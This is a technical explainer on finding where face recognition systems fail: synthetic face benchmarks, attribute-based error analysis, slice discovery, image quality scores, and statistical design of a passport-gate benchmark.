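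The guaranteed distance would have to be 0.8, the limit for a smile, to cover the whole ellipsoid in this way. For 500 generated people, it averaged 0.67 with ArcFace and 0.58 and 0.53 with the two FaceNets. Pérez and colleagues describe the certified accuracy within the ellipsoid as remarkably low and conclude that stronger attacks could fool the networks.

An edit that hasn't been proved safe doesn't necessarily cause an error, and a better proof might cover more edits. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system, which nobody operates. Estimating p_A took 10,000 random edits per face, and a passport gate would first have to convert each traveller's photograph into a latent code. Even a complete guarantee would cover only the five kinds of edit that the generator can make.

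### Changing one attribute at a time

Searches find failures, but the cause is often unclear because the failing face differs from others in many ways. Controlled experiments change one attribute and keep the rest fixed. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues did this for gender classification in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020). They generated grids of faces in which, for example, hair gets longer from left to right and skin gets darker from top to bottom.

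A conventional study of photographs of members of parliament, the same photographs that *Gender Shades* used, found that errors depended on gender and skin colour. The synthetic grids instead pointed to gender, hair length, age and facial hair. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs had short hair, so a classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men could appear to have a problem with dark skin. The conventional finding still describes who suffered the errors in that collection, but only adding more dark-skinned women to the training data might not fix those errors.

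Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan extended the method to recognition in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023). They generated 100 starting faces and made six versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and three racial groups. They then varied the pose, lighting, age or expression of each version, which produced 10,200 images. From these they formed 12,000 intended genuine pairs and 36,000 intended impostor pairs. The two faces in each impostor pair were of the same race and gender.

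Generated faces have no identity records to check, so Liang and colleagues asked nine people to rate each pair on a five-point scale from 0 ("likely same") to 1 ("likely different"). They dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five. A pair counted as genuine if this average was 0.3 or less, regardless of whether it was generated to show one person or two. For example, if the ratings are 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the middle five average 0.25, so the pair counts as genuine even though two people leaned towards "different".

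The three networks tested made the fewest errors on white faces. One did much worse on Black women when the pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when age changed. Pose and expression affected the networks more than age and lighting did, even though heads turned by no more than 30 degrees. The annotators' judgements did not differ noticeably between groups, which is evidence against the explanation that the edits simply changed the identity of faces more in some groups than in others.

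This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of photographs from the web, but it has two weaknesses. The generator may produce Black or East Asian faces with less variety than white ones, which would bring strangers' embeddings closer together and look like a fault in the recognition network. Liang and colleagues also could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world, which matters because people tend to recognise faces from their own group more easily.

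### When an edit changes the person

If an edit turns a face into that of a different person, even a similar-looking one, a network that rejects the pair is right, and the benchmark wrongly records a failure. The risk is greatest in a search, which favours any edit that lowers the similarity score, including one that changes the identity. In their preprint, Pérez and colleagues identify two common kinds of bad example among the failures that PGD found: portraits that had visible flaws before editing, and children, whose faces change in many ways at once when the generator alters their age. They also attribute some of the pose failures to flaws that appear at steep angles.

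Liang and colleagues found a significant number of pairs on which people disagreed with the intended identity. Without the human check, these would have counted as network errors. A similar check on the 753 ArcFace failures would show how many are genuine. With nine annotators per pair, it would need fewer than 7,000 answers.

Another recognition network could judge whether an edited face still shows the same person with less human effort, but that network may share the weakness under test. *AlignFace* (2026) instead builds a similarity measure from human judgements. Participants saw edited versions of a face and chose which looked more like the original, both overall and on single attributes such as lip colour. A measure like this could screen out the worst edits before people check the rest. It could not replace the human check, because different people, such as siblings, can look very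 similar.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, as the passport officers' mistakes with candidate lists show. If nine annotators and a network disagree about whether two real photographs show the same person, a record such as a birth certificate can show which judgment was right, but synthetic faces have no such records.

### Diffusion models

Since about 2022, diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, have replaced older generators in much of this research. They can generate more varied faces, which should help with extreme head poses and difficult lighting. So far, researchers have used them mainly to produce training data, to attack recognition systems, as in *DiffAttack* (2026), and to study bias. Much less work has used them to map the conditions under which a network fails.

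*GANDiff-FR* (Reaj, Fahad and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a controlled experiment. It used StyleGAN3 to generate 1,000 synthetic people in five demographic groups, and a diffusion model to change their pose, lighting or expression one at a time. It attributed 42% of the remaining bias to lighting and reported correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 between its synthetic results and the gaps between groups on three real datasets.

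These figures should be read with caution. The paper gives the largest gap between groups as 6.3 percentage points for ArcFace and 2.5 for AdaFace, but its results table implies 4.4 and 1.3. It tested only three networks, and it used a face recognition network to keep the identity constant in the starting portraits, so a weakness that network shares with the tested ones could have shaped the dataset. The design is still worth repeating with more networks and with people checking each pair.

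### Do the failures carry over to real photographs?

Ruiz and colleagues write down what a tester needs from a simulator. If each simulated pair has a real counterpart with the same settings, their losses should usually be close:

P( |L_simulated − L_real| < ε ) > θ

for a small ε and a θ near 1. This is a demanding condition, because two datasets can have the same average error while the network fails on different people in each. Ruiz and colleagues verified the link only for head pose, and their supplement calls verification with real data the most challenging part of the research.

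Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021) made a more direct comparison in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*. They built a synthetic imitation of Multi-PIE, a set of studio photographs with controlled light, expression and pose, and tested the same networks on both. The table shows the FNMR at an FMR of one in 1,000.

| Network | Light, real | Light, synthetic | Expression, real | Expression, synthetic | Pose, real | Pose, synthetic |
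|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 11% | 12% | 30% | 25% | 55% | 51% |
| ArcFace, retrained | 8% | 10% | 16% | 44% | 40% | 47% |
| Inception-ResNet v1 | 5% | 9% | 14% | 50% | 50% | 47% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 7% | 8% | 15% | 45% | 26% | 44% |

Synthetic lighting was a good substitute for real lighting. Synthetic expressions tripled the error rate of one network and slightly lowered that of another, so a tester who relied on them would have reported severe failures that real expressions did not cause. The edits may have been too strong, since same-person pairs with different expressions scored lower when synthetic than when real. Colbois and colleagues blame the generator more, because it made different people look too alike. High-scoring impostor pairs then raise the threshold, so same-person pairs fail even if their edits are good. Each version had only 64 people, so a few look-alikes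 could have a large effect.

The best synthetic sets have since improved. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran 24 networks on 12 synthetic and seven real test sets and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the networks rank in the same order on two sets, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Synthetic set | Average rank correlation with real sets | At zero false matches |
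|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Vec2Face | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| SynMulti-PIE (by Colbois and colleagues) | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.52 | −0.56 |

Vec2Face and MorphFace, which combines a diffusion model with a 3D face model, agree with the real sets about as well as the real sets agree with each other. The last two sets in the table did worst, although they were designed for testing and MorphFace and Vec2Face were originally training data. In ControlFace10k, different people look too similar for the test to work.

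Ranking 24 networks is easier when they range from weak to excellent, and a good ranking does not mean that the error rates are right. At the threshold with no false matches, the FNMR on MorphFace or Vec2Face differed from that on real sets by an average of 24 percentage points. The most similar of 3,000 pairs of strangers determines that threshold, so one unrealistic pair can distort it. Rankings also do not show whether a network fails under the same conditions on synthetic and real faces, as a search for failure regions requires.

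Training results suggest that synthetic faces still fall short on profile views. According to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), an earlier study led by Borsukiewicz, a network trained on VariFace, a leading synthetic set, scored 99.6% on LFW, compared with 99.8% after training on a large set of real photographs. On a test that pairs frontal with profile views, its error rate was about four times as high, at 3.6% compared with 0.9%. The real training set was nearly three times as large, which may explain part of the gap. Too little variety within each synthetic person is another possible cause, although *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) found that brightness, quality, age and head angle varied about as much in five synthetic sets as in real photographs. It also shows examples from all five sets in which pictures labelled as one person look like several people.

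A failure found by searching synthetic faces is a hypothesis about real faces. If the failure involves glasses, a tester can check it by photographing volunteers with and without them. A failure on a particular simulated face is much harder to check because, as Ruiz and colleagues point out in their supplement, it is almost impossible to find a real person who closely matches that face on dozens of shape and texture parameters. The tester has to translate the face into a broader condition, such as a receding jaw seen from the front and in profile, and then look for that condition in photographs of real people.

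## Finding failure regions in real photographs

Testers can also search for failures in existing photographs. This rules out a face generator as the cause of a failure, but testers can't add conditions missing from the photographs, and some conditions nearly always occur together. The methods in the table differ mainly in what the tester needs beforehand.

| Method | Input | Output | Main blind spot |
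|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing labelled conditions | Test results and labels such as "hat" | An error rate for each label | Conditions that nobody labelled |
| Slice discovery | Test results and an embedding of what each picture shows | Groups of similar cases with many errors | Conditions that the embedding doesn't capture |
| Quality scores | Single photographs | A ranking from least to most usable | Failures in good photographs |

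### Comparing error rates across labels

If photographs are labelled by condition, a tester can sort them and calculate an error rate for each condition. Gross, Shi and Cohn (2001) did this in *Quo vadis Face Recognition?* with 37,954 photographs from three collections. The most detailed collection showed 68 people from 13 camera positions, with 21 flashes firing one after another, so the researchers could vary the pose or the lighting alone. They tested two academic methods and FaceIt, a leading commercial product at the time. Everyone they searched for was in the gallery, and a search succeeded if the right person came first. The table shows FaceIt's success rate with a frontal gallery.

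| Head angle | Turned left | Turned right |
|---|---|---|
| 16–17° | 93% | 93% |
| 31–32° | 75% | 62% |
| 44–47° | 7–13% | 3–6% |
| 62–66° | 3% | 3% |

Guessing would succeed 1.5% of the time, so within about 30 degrees of head rotation FaceIt went from recognising nearly everyone to recognising almost no one. Gross and colleagues write that its accuracy stayed above 90% up to 32 degrees, but their own figures show 62–75% at that angle. Algorithms now handle turned heads much better, but a tester can still find the edge of a failure region this way.

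Labels that are too broad can hide a failure. FaceIt recognised 81% of people in scarves but only 10% of people in sunglasses, while the older Eigenfaces method recognised 27% in scarves and 48% in sunglasses. If both had been labelled simply as covered faces, the averages would have been about 46% for FaceIt and 38% for Eigenfaces, and a buyer would not have learned that the two systems had opposite weaknesses.

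Gross and colleagues also tested changes in pose and lighting together. In frontal pictures, FaceIt recognised everyone when a flash fired in a lit room, and 91% with the room lights off. The researchers report that changing both pose and lighting significantly reduced accuracy. One of the two views they tested was a profile, in which FaceIt had recognised only 1–3% of people in ordinary room light, so bad lighting could hardly reduce accuracy further. The other view, from slightly below the face, is better evidence because FaceIt had recognised 93% of people there in room light. It performed poorly from this view when the light in the two pictures came from very different directions.

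### Forty-seven attributes

Photographing every condition on purpose limits a collection to a few dozen or a few hundred people. *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues, 2021) instead used 3.3 million existing photographs of about 9,000 people, labelled for 47 attributes such as hats, hair colour and nose shape. The study tested versions of FaceNet and ArcFace that shared a network design and training data. For each attribute, it measured errors separately in photographs with and without that attribute. The table shows the FNMR at an FMR of one in 1,000.

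| Attribute | FaceNet, with | FaceNet, without | ArcFace, with | ArcFace, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructed forehead | 60.0% | 31.1% | 13.0% | 6.1% |
| Hat | 55.6% | 30.4% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Blond hair | 52.0% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Eyeglasses | 43.2% | 29.2% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| Brown eyes | 42.0% | 33.6% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| Wavy hair | 41.0% | 34.2% | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Necktie | 19.7% | 41.0% | 3.8% | 8.5% |

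Hats and covered foreheads roughly doubled the error rate of both networks. Other effects depended on the network or the threshold. Blond hair made no difference to ArcFace at this setting, but at an FMR of one in 10,000, ArcFace's FNMR was 12.4% for blond people and 10.2% for everyone else.

To check whether unequal group sizes had distorted a result, Terhörst and colleagues drew random groups of the same sizes as the real ones. If the error rates of the random groups differed by more than 10%, they declared the result invalid. This rule seems too strict in some cases. For ArcFace, it invalidated a gap between the error rates for Asian faces (16.7%) and all others (6.8%), because the smaller random groups had an error rate of 6.0% and the larger ones 7.2%. But small group size seems to have lowered the measured error rate, so it can't explain why the rate was higher for the Asian group,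 which was the smaller one. The gap is even wider when the Asian group is compared with random groups of its own size.

These figures have two limits for someone who runs a passport gate. They come from comparing photos of people in hats with each other, whereas a gate compares a traveller in a hat with a bare-headed portrait. Terhörst and colleagues also appear to have set a separate threshold for each group. If strangers in hats look alike to the algorithm, the threshold for hats rises and so does the FNMR. At a gate with one threshold for everyone, the same weakness would cause false matches instead.

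### Attributes that occur together

A necktie itself is unlikely to make a face easier to recognise. People in ties are often public figures in well-lit, frontal portraits, which could explain the result. Terhörst and colleagues doubt this explanation because the result passed their validity check. But that check uses random groups, which can only reveal a problem with group size, so it would not show whether ties appear in better photographs.

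The researchers calculated how strongly the labels for the 47 attributes correlate and asked readers to keep these correlations in mind, but did not adjust the error rates for them. For example, square faces had lower error rates than others, but the label "square face" often occurs with "male".

A tester can adjust for confounding factors, such as whether a picture was taken outdoors, by comparing only pairs that share them. Suppose a system fails on 10% of outdoor pairs and 2% of indoor pairs, whether or not people wear hats. If 80% of the hat pairs and 20% of the bare-headed pairs are outdoor pictures, the error rates are 8.4% with hats and 3.6% without. Hats seem to more than double the error rate, but the difference disappears when the tester compares outdoor pairs only with outdoor pairs and indoor pairs only with indoor pairs.

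Splitting the pairs by a second condition works only if someone has labelled that condition too, and every split leaves fewer pairs in each group. An earlier test of commercial systems compared indoor with outdoor photographs and found that lighting was a serious problem. Gross and colleagues worked in a controlled studio, where they could change only the flash, and the better algorithms performed well. They concluded that the earlier failures came mainly from the way cameras adjust exposure and contrast, which an operator can address by changing the settings.

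### Grouping errors without labels

Slice discovery groups errors automatically, so it can find conditions nobody thought to label. A slice is a subset of the test data with something in common, much like the blindspots defined earlier. Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues published Domino, a slice discovery method for image classifiers, in 2022. It starts from test images, their correct labels and the classifier's predictions.

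1. A general-purpose network that has learned from pictures and captions turns each image into an embedding. It places pictures close to phrases that describe them.
2. A clustering program groups images that have similar content and similar errors.
3. For the groups with the most errors, the program compares the average embedding with a list of phrases and picks the closest as a description, such as "a person in a scarf".

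The clustering step fits a mixture model, which assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden groups. The program chooses the groups that maximise

Σ_i log Σ_s P(s) · P(z_i | s) · [ P(y_i | s) · P(ŷ_i | s) ]^γ

where z_i is the embedding of image i, y_i is its correct label, ŷ_i is the prediction and s runs over the groups. The number γ sets how much the errors count. If γ is 0, the program groups images by content alone, and a few failures on scarves can disappear among hundreds of ordinary winter pictures. If γ is very large, it collects the errors into groups whose pictures have nothing in common.

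Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 slices whose weaknesses they already knew, and it found 36% of them. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has no weak slices. When a search does find groups of images, people still have to interpret them. In the user study in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, 15 people looked at groups from two discovery methods and tried to work out where an object detector failed. The groups helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but participants still had trouble forming a correct hypothesis from a set of pictures.

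### From single images to pairs of faces

Face recognition fails on pairs of photographs, so slice discovery needs some changes. The program needs a description of each pair that doesn't depend on which photograph comes first. One option is to use the average of the two embeddings together with the size of their difference:

u = (a + b)/2 and v = |a − b|

If one number in the embedding is 1 for glasses and 0 for no glasses, a pair of photographs with glasses in both has an average of 1 and a difference of 0. A pair with glasses in only one has an average of 0.5 and a difference of 1. The clustering program can then separate the first kind of pair from the second, which may be harder to match.

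The embeddings for this step should come from a general-purpose network, which keeps information about glasses, pose and other variations that the recognition network under test is trained to ignore. However, a general-purpose network may also group the pictures by celebrity. Genuine and impostor pairs need separate searches because they fail for different reasons. The search can also use how far a score is from the threshold, which is more informative than whether the result is right or wrong.

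One bad photograph can produce dozens of failed pairs that look like a large failure region, so the tester should count the people in each region as well as the pairs.

Most published demonstrations of slice discovery are on classifiers. Some use photographs of celebrities, but only to label attributes such as hair colour. The version for pairs is a plausible adaptation, but it has no track record in face recognition.

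### Quality scores and discard curves

A quality score is a prediction made from a single photograph, before any comparison. Busch (2026), in *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ*, explains that "quality" can mean how useful a picture is to a recognition system, as distinct from how good it looks. OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality) is free software that implements an international standard for such scores. Its overall score comes from MagFace, a recognition network trained to give easily recognised faces longer embeddings. Cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length, so the length can be used to indicate how easily a face is recognised.

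Testers judge a quality score with an error-versus-discard curve. They discard the photographs with the lowest scores, a few at a time, and recalculate the FNMR for the rest. *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) gives an example with eight genuine pairs.

| Quality score | Similarity score | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 94 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 74 | 0.60 | No |
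| 68 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 57 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 32 | 0.72 | No |
| 29 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 27 | 0.57 | No |

Three of the eight pairs fail. The next table shows what happens as the tester discards pairs, starting with the lowest quality score, and what would happen if the three failures had the three lowest scores.

| Pairs discarded | Failures left | FNMR | FNMR with a perfect quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
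| 0 | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 2 of 7 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 2 of 6 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 25.0% | 0% |

The FNMR rises after the second discard because the photograph with a quality score of 29 had matched easily. The last failure has a quality score of 74, and the tester would have to discard five other pairs before reaching it.

NIST draws the same curve for border photographs compared with visa portraits, and uses the combined results of 15 recognition algorithms to decide which pairs fail. The false non-match rate (FNMR) starts at 5%, so a perfect quality score would bring it to zero once the worst 5% of photographs were discarded. Judging by the scale of Yang's chart, the quality algorithms shown still left roughly half of the failures after NIST discarded 10% of the photographs.

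### Poor scores on photographs that match

According to Singal's September 2026 account, the tests mentioned earlier, in which poor quality scores did not always predict a failed match, came from NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR. The DHS study tested OFIQ with 16 commercial recognition systems. According to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*, the systems were highly accurate even on faces with very low OFIQ scores, and filtering out poor photographs did not substantially reduce errors. In some cases, retaking a photograph took extra time without noticeably improving its quality.

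Busch, who works on OFIQ, disagrees with the study's conclusion. In Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*, he argues that the size of the dataset and the choice of recognition systems make the study less relevant to OFIQ's intended users. He also points out that OFIQ performs best in NIST's discard curves. Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool* reports a test by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs Europe's border databases, in which OFIQ predicted the accuracy of the agency's matching system much better than the system vendor's own quality software did.

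Both sides can be right, because a quality score can be better than its competitors and still be of little use when failures are rare. The best algorithm in October's NIST results failed on 0.14% of border photographs, or 1,400 in a million. Discarding the worst 5% by quality would remove 50,000 of those million photographs, and even if these included every failure, 97% of them would have matched. NIST's curve starts at a failure rate of 5%, so discarding low-quality photographs can remove many more failures.

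In 2008, *Predicting Biometric Facial Recognition Failure with Similarity Surfaces and Support Vector Machines*, by Scheirer, Bendale and Boult, had already reported that four measures of image quality were unsuitable for predicting failures on 12,000 outdoor photographs. The pattern of similarity scores in a gallery search predicted them better. If the top three candidates score 0.81, 0.45 and 0.44, the first is probably right, but scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 suggest that the top match is little better than a guess. Scheirer and colleagues trained a classifier on the gaps between the best score and the next nine. They also shifted the eye positions used for alignment by a few pixels and looked at how the scores changed, which could reveal an alignment failure.

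This method requires running a search first, and it doesn't identify what is wrong with the photograph. It would also probably miss a wrong match that scores far above everyone else in the gallery, such as a twin.

### Using quality scores to look for failures

Picking out the lowest-quality photographs is a poor way to find failure points, since most of those photographs may still match. Failures among high-quality photographs are more interesting because poor image quality doesn't explain them, as with the pair in Yang's example that failed despite a quality score of 74. A tester can collect such pairs and look for something they share, such as a long time between the two photographs or a new beard.

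OFIQ's overall score could also be low for a clear photograph of a face that MagFace handles badly, and a tester might then wrongly blame the camera.

Separate measurements of each defect are more useful for this purpose. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025) covers software that detects specific defects. In a passport photograph, such software might measure a head turn of 20 degrees and detect a slightly open mouth and glasses. A tester can group photographs by these measurements and compare error rates between groups, without paying people to label millions of pictures.

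None of this helps much with false matches. Grother (2021) notes that overexposure or similar patterns of hair on the face cause some of them, but a score for one photograph can't reveal a look-alike, because it contains no information about who else is in the gallery.

### Regions that look bad by chance

All these searches examine many subsets of the data, and some subsets will look bad by luck. With Terhörst's 47 attributes, a tester who examines them two at a time has 1,081 combinations. Each has four cells, such as "hat, no glasses", which makes 4,324 cells in total. Suppose the true FNMR is 2% in every cell and the tester has 50 genuine pairs for each. The probability that a given cell has five or more failures, an apparent FNMR of at least 10%, is

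1 − Σ_(k=0 to 4) C(50, k) · 0.02^k · 0.98^(50−k) = 0.32%

About 14 of the 4,324 cells will therefore look at least five times worse than they are, so a report that listed only these cells would be convincing but wrong about all of them.

The remedy is to confirm each region on fresh data. Before searching, the tester sets aside some of the people in the collection. After the search, the tester writes down the exact definition of each suspicious region and counts the failures in it among the people set aside. Suppose 14 of 15 suspicious cells are flukes and the other is a real failure region with an FNMR of 15%. With 50 fresh pairs in each cell, the chance of seeing five or more failures again is as follows.

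| Cells | True FNMR | Chance that one cell fails again | Expected number of cells that fail again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 flukes | 2% | 0.32% | 0.04 |
| 1 failure region | 15% | 89% | 0.89 |

The second test removes nearly all the flukes and usually keeps the real region. It also satisfies the Bonferroni correction, a common rule for multiple tests that divides the usual 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of regions tested. For 15 regions, the limit is 0.33% each.

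The fresh data should contain new people, since new pairs of the same photographs would mostly repeat the same errors. If the suspected failure concerns one person, the tester needs new photographs of that person instead. For slice discovery, the program should assign the new pairs to groups by content alone, because using their errors too would give the suspected group a high error rate by construction.

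Gross and colleagues ran an early check of this kind. In a collection of 116 people, they unexpectedly found that FaceIt recognised women more often than men (92% compared with 83%). They repeated the test on a separate collection of 1,199 people and got 94% for women and 88% for men, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The finding was evidently real for FaceIt, although many later algorithms make more errors on women.

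Repeating a test on new photographs can rule out a chance result, but it can't separate the effects of conditions that tend to occur together. Another million web photographs would probably show the same advantage for neckties, because people in ties would still tend to have better portraits. A tester would have to photograph the same people with and without a tie to find out whether the tie itself matters.

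## How to build a benchmark that targets failure points

A search for failure regions usually examines one algorithm. A benchmark tests every algorithm under the same conditions, so buyers can compare the results and developers can check whether a new version has fixed an old weakness. Singh and colleagues asked for such a benchmark without describing one. A tester could build one for a passport gate in eight steps:

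1. List the variations that the gate will meet.
2. Choose a few measurable levels for each.
3. Collect or generate pairs for each cell, meaning each combination of levels.
4. Have people confirm who is in each pair.
5. Fix one threshold for all cells.
6. Report the error rate in every cell, including the worst.
7. Test more conditions around each bad cell.
8. Keep part of the data secret.

### Conditions and levels

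Officers who help rejected travellers can note what was unusual about each one, and the tester can use these notes to list conditions that cause failures in practice. The tester can find more conditions by searching synthetic faces and old photographs. Each condition then needs levels that another tester could reproduce, such as 50 lux rather than "dim", which people interpret differently.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
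|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head angle | 0° | 20° | 40° | 60° |
| Light | 500 lux, even | 50 lux, even | From one side | From behind |
| Covering | None | Glasses | Cap | Scarf over the chin |
| Distance between the eyes | 90 pixels | 60 pixels | 40 pixels | 20 pixels |
| Expression | Neutral | Smile | Mouth open | Eyes half closed |

Testing five factors at four levels each gives 4^5 = 1,024 combinations, and a sixth factor would raise that to 4,096. A photographer can vary the first five in one session. Testing the effect of ageing requires old photographs or volunteers who return years later. Sex and skin tone can't be varied within one volunteer, so the tester has to recruit people who differ in them. Reporting each combination separately for eight groups of people takes eight times as many volunteers.

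ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024), a voluntary standard for measuring differences between demographic groups, advises testers not to infer someone's group from the face photograph. If software sorts people by face width, a distorting lens can change both the measured width and the similarity score, making the two seem related. The same caution makes sense for conditions such as head angle. A tester can set the angle with marks on the floor instead of relying on software, which may misjudge it in exactly the pictures that cause failures.

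### Collecting pairs and confirming identity

At a gate, the system compares a new photograph with an ordinary portrait, so a genuine pair should consist of a volunteer's portrait and a photograph of the same volunteer taken in the cell's condition. Each volunteer should supply only one genuine pair per cell, because pairs from the same person tend to fail together. The same volunteers can be photographed for every cell.

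Testers who build a benchmark from existing photographs need people to check the images. *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) presents three test sets that each concentrate on one difficulty. For Hadrian, the set that covers facial hair, software labelled the beards and moustaches in about 253,000 mugshots. Genuine pairs show the same man clean-shaven in one photograph and with a full beard in the other, and impostor pairs show two different men with beards. The team then reviewed the roughly 9,600 pairs that remained after automatic filtering and rejected 866 (9%), 822 because the facial hair was wrong for the test and 44 because the identity label was wrong.

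Those 44 pairs are 0.46% of the total, while the best algorithm in NIST's October results failed on only 0.20% of genuine mugshot pairs. Without the review, wrong labels could have accounted for more of the measured errors than a leading algorithm's real mistakes.

The automatic filtering is harder to defend because it may have removed correctly labelled pairs. To remove probable label errors, the team discarded genuine pairs that a recognition network scored below 0.3 and impostor pairs that it scored above 0.7. A benchmark of failure points should include correctly labelled pairs with such scores, for example two photos of a man whose beard reduces their score to 0.1. Reviewers could have checked the pairs before the team discarded them, ideally without seeing the scores.

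Reviewers can also judge whether a face is recognisable at all. If people can't match the pairs in a cell either, the tester should still publish the cell's error rate but note that the photographs may be the cause of the errors.

### How many pairs a cell needs

Suppose an algorithm makes no errors on n independent pairs. If its true error rate in that cell were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

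(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The British edition of the international standard on biometric testing lists this shortcut as the "Rule of 3" (BSI, 2006). A cell with 300 pairs and no errors therefore has an error rate of at most about 1%. The full grid would need 1,024 × 300 = 307,200 pairs.

Zero errors is a demanding requirement. An algorithm with a true FNMR of 0.2% has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 300 pairs. One error raises the upper confidence limit on FNMR to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

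Testers often use the "Rule of 30" to estimate the error rate, under which 30 observed errors give 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. Observing 30 errors takes about 3,000 pairs when the error rate is 1% and 150 when it is 20%.

Finding a severe failure therefore takes far fewer pairs than showing that a cell is safe. Thirty pairs will produce three or more errors 96% of the time in a cell with an FNMR of 20%, but only 0.3% of the time in a cell with an FNMR of 1%. A tester could screen all 1,024 cells with 30 pairs each, or 30,720 in total, and retest every cell with at least three errors on 300 new people. If the other cells all had an FNMR of 1%, only three or four of them would be retested unnecessarily. However, a cell with no errors in 30 pairs could still have an FNMR of nearly 10%.

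### Covering combinations with fewer cells

A small example shows how a tester can leave out most cells and still try every pair of conditions. Three factors with two levels each have eight combinations, but four cells are enough:

| Head | Light | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Bright | No |
| Frontal | Dim | Yes |
| Turned | Bright | Yes |
| Turned | Dim | No |

A benchmark can combine conditions using an orthogonal array in which every pair of levels from different factors, such as a turned head and glasses, appears once. For five factors with four levels each, the smallest such array has 16 cells. Larger arrays cover every combination of levels from three or four factors.

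| What the design covers | Cells | Pairs, at 300 per cell | Pairs for 95% confidence in all cells at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of two levels | 16 | 4,800 | 9,200 |
| Every combination of three | 64 | 19,200 | 45,600 |
| Every combination of four | 256 | 76,800 | 217,600 |
| The full grid | 1,024 | 307,200 | 1,011,700 |

The numbers in the last column are larger because each cell's limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. With 16 independent cells, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could reach 56%. The Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to 574 pairs per cell. The correction remains valid when the same volunteers are photographed for every cell, so 574 people with one portrait and 16 test photographs each would be enough.

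In the small example, a network that fails only on turned heads in dim light with glasses would pass, because no cell has all three. The 16-cell design includes 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three levels, so it would miss three quarters of such failures. For a first benchmark, 16 cells are feasible, but 64 would be much better. The larger design is more practical than it looks because software can apply some conditions, such as low resolution, to existing photographs.

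### False matches need far more pairs

The same rule makes the false match rate very expensive to limit, because operators want it to be so low.

| Upper limit on the FMR | Independent impostor pairs per cell | 16 cells | 1,024 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 48,000 | 3.1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4.8 million | 307 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 48 million | 3.1 billion |

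Impostor pairs are easier to make than genuine ones, since 2,500 people form more than three million pairs. But these pairs are not independent, and the comparisons among IJB-C's 3,531 people were statistically equivalent to slightly fewer than three million independent ones. A tester would therefore need several thousand people in every cell.

Extrapolating the FMR from a lenient threshold to a strict one is risky. Dai and colleagues found that impostor scores that agree at a lenient threshold can differ widely at a strict one.

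A tester with a limited budget would do better to look for cells where the FMR is far above the nominal rate. In one of Grother's examples, men born in Ghana had an FMR of one in 1,550, so 10,000 independent pairs of them would produce about six false matches. At the nominal rate of one in 33,000, they would usually produce none. The tester should concentrate on people of the same sex, age and origin, on relatives, and on pairs in which both photographs are badly degraded.

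### One threshold for every cell

The tester should set the threshold on ordinary impostor pairs, at the FMR the operator wants, and use that same threshold on every test set. Wu and colleagues instead followed the procedure used with LFW, which tunes the threshold to each test set. They split each set into ten parts, chose the threshold that worked best on nine, scored the tenth, and repeated this for each part.

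The effect is easy to see in ND-Twins, their set of identical twins, on which 15 networks averaged 71.6%. A high threshold can separate some of the twins, but it also rejects some genuine pairs. A passport gate can't raise its threshold just for twins, and at a threshold suited to strangers, nearly all identical twins falsely match.

### Reporting the results

For each cell, the tester should publish the number of pairs, the number of errors, the confidence limits and the share of pairs in which the software found no face. Average scores would also help, since they show whether a cell that passed was close to failing.

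As with any suspicious region, the tester should measure the worst cell again on new people before publishing its error rate as the worst-case error. If all 16 cells have a true FNMR of 2% and 300 pairs each, the highest measured rate will be 3.7% or more by chance about half the time.

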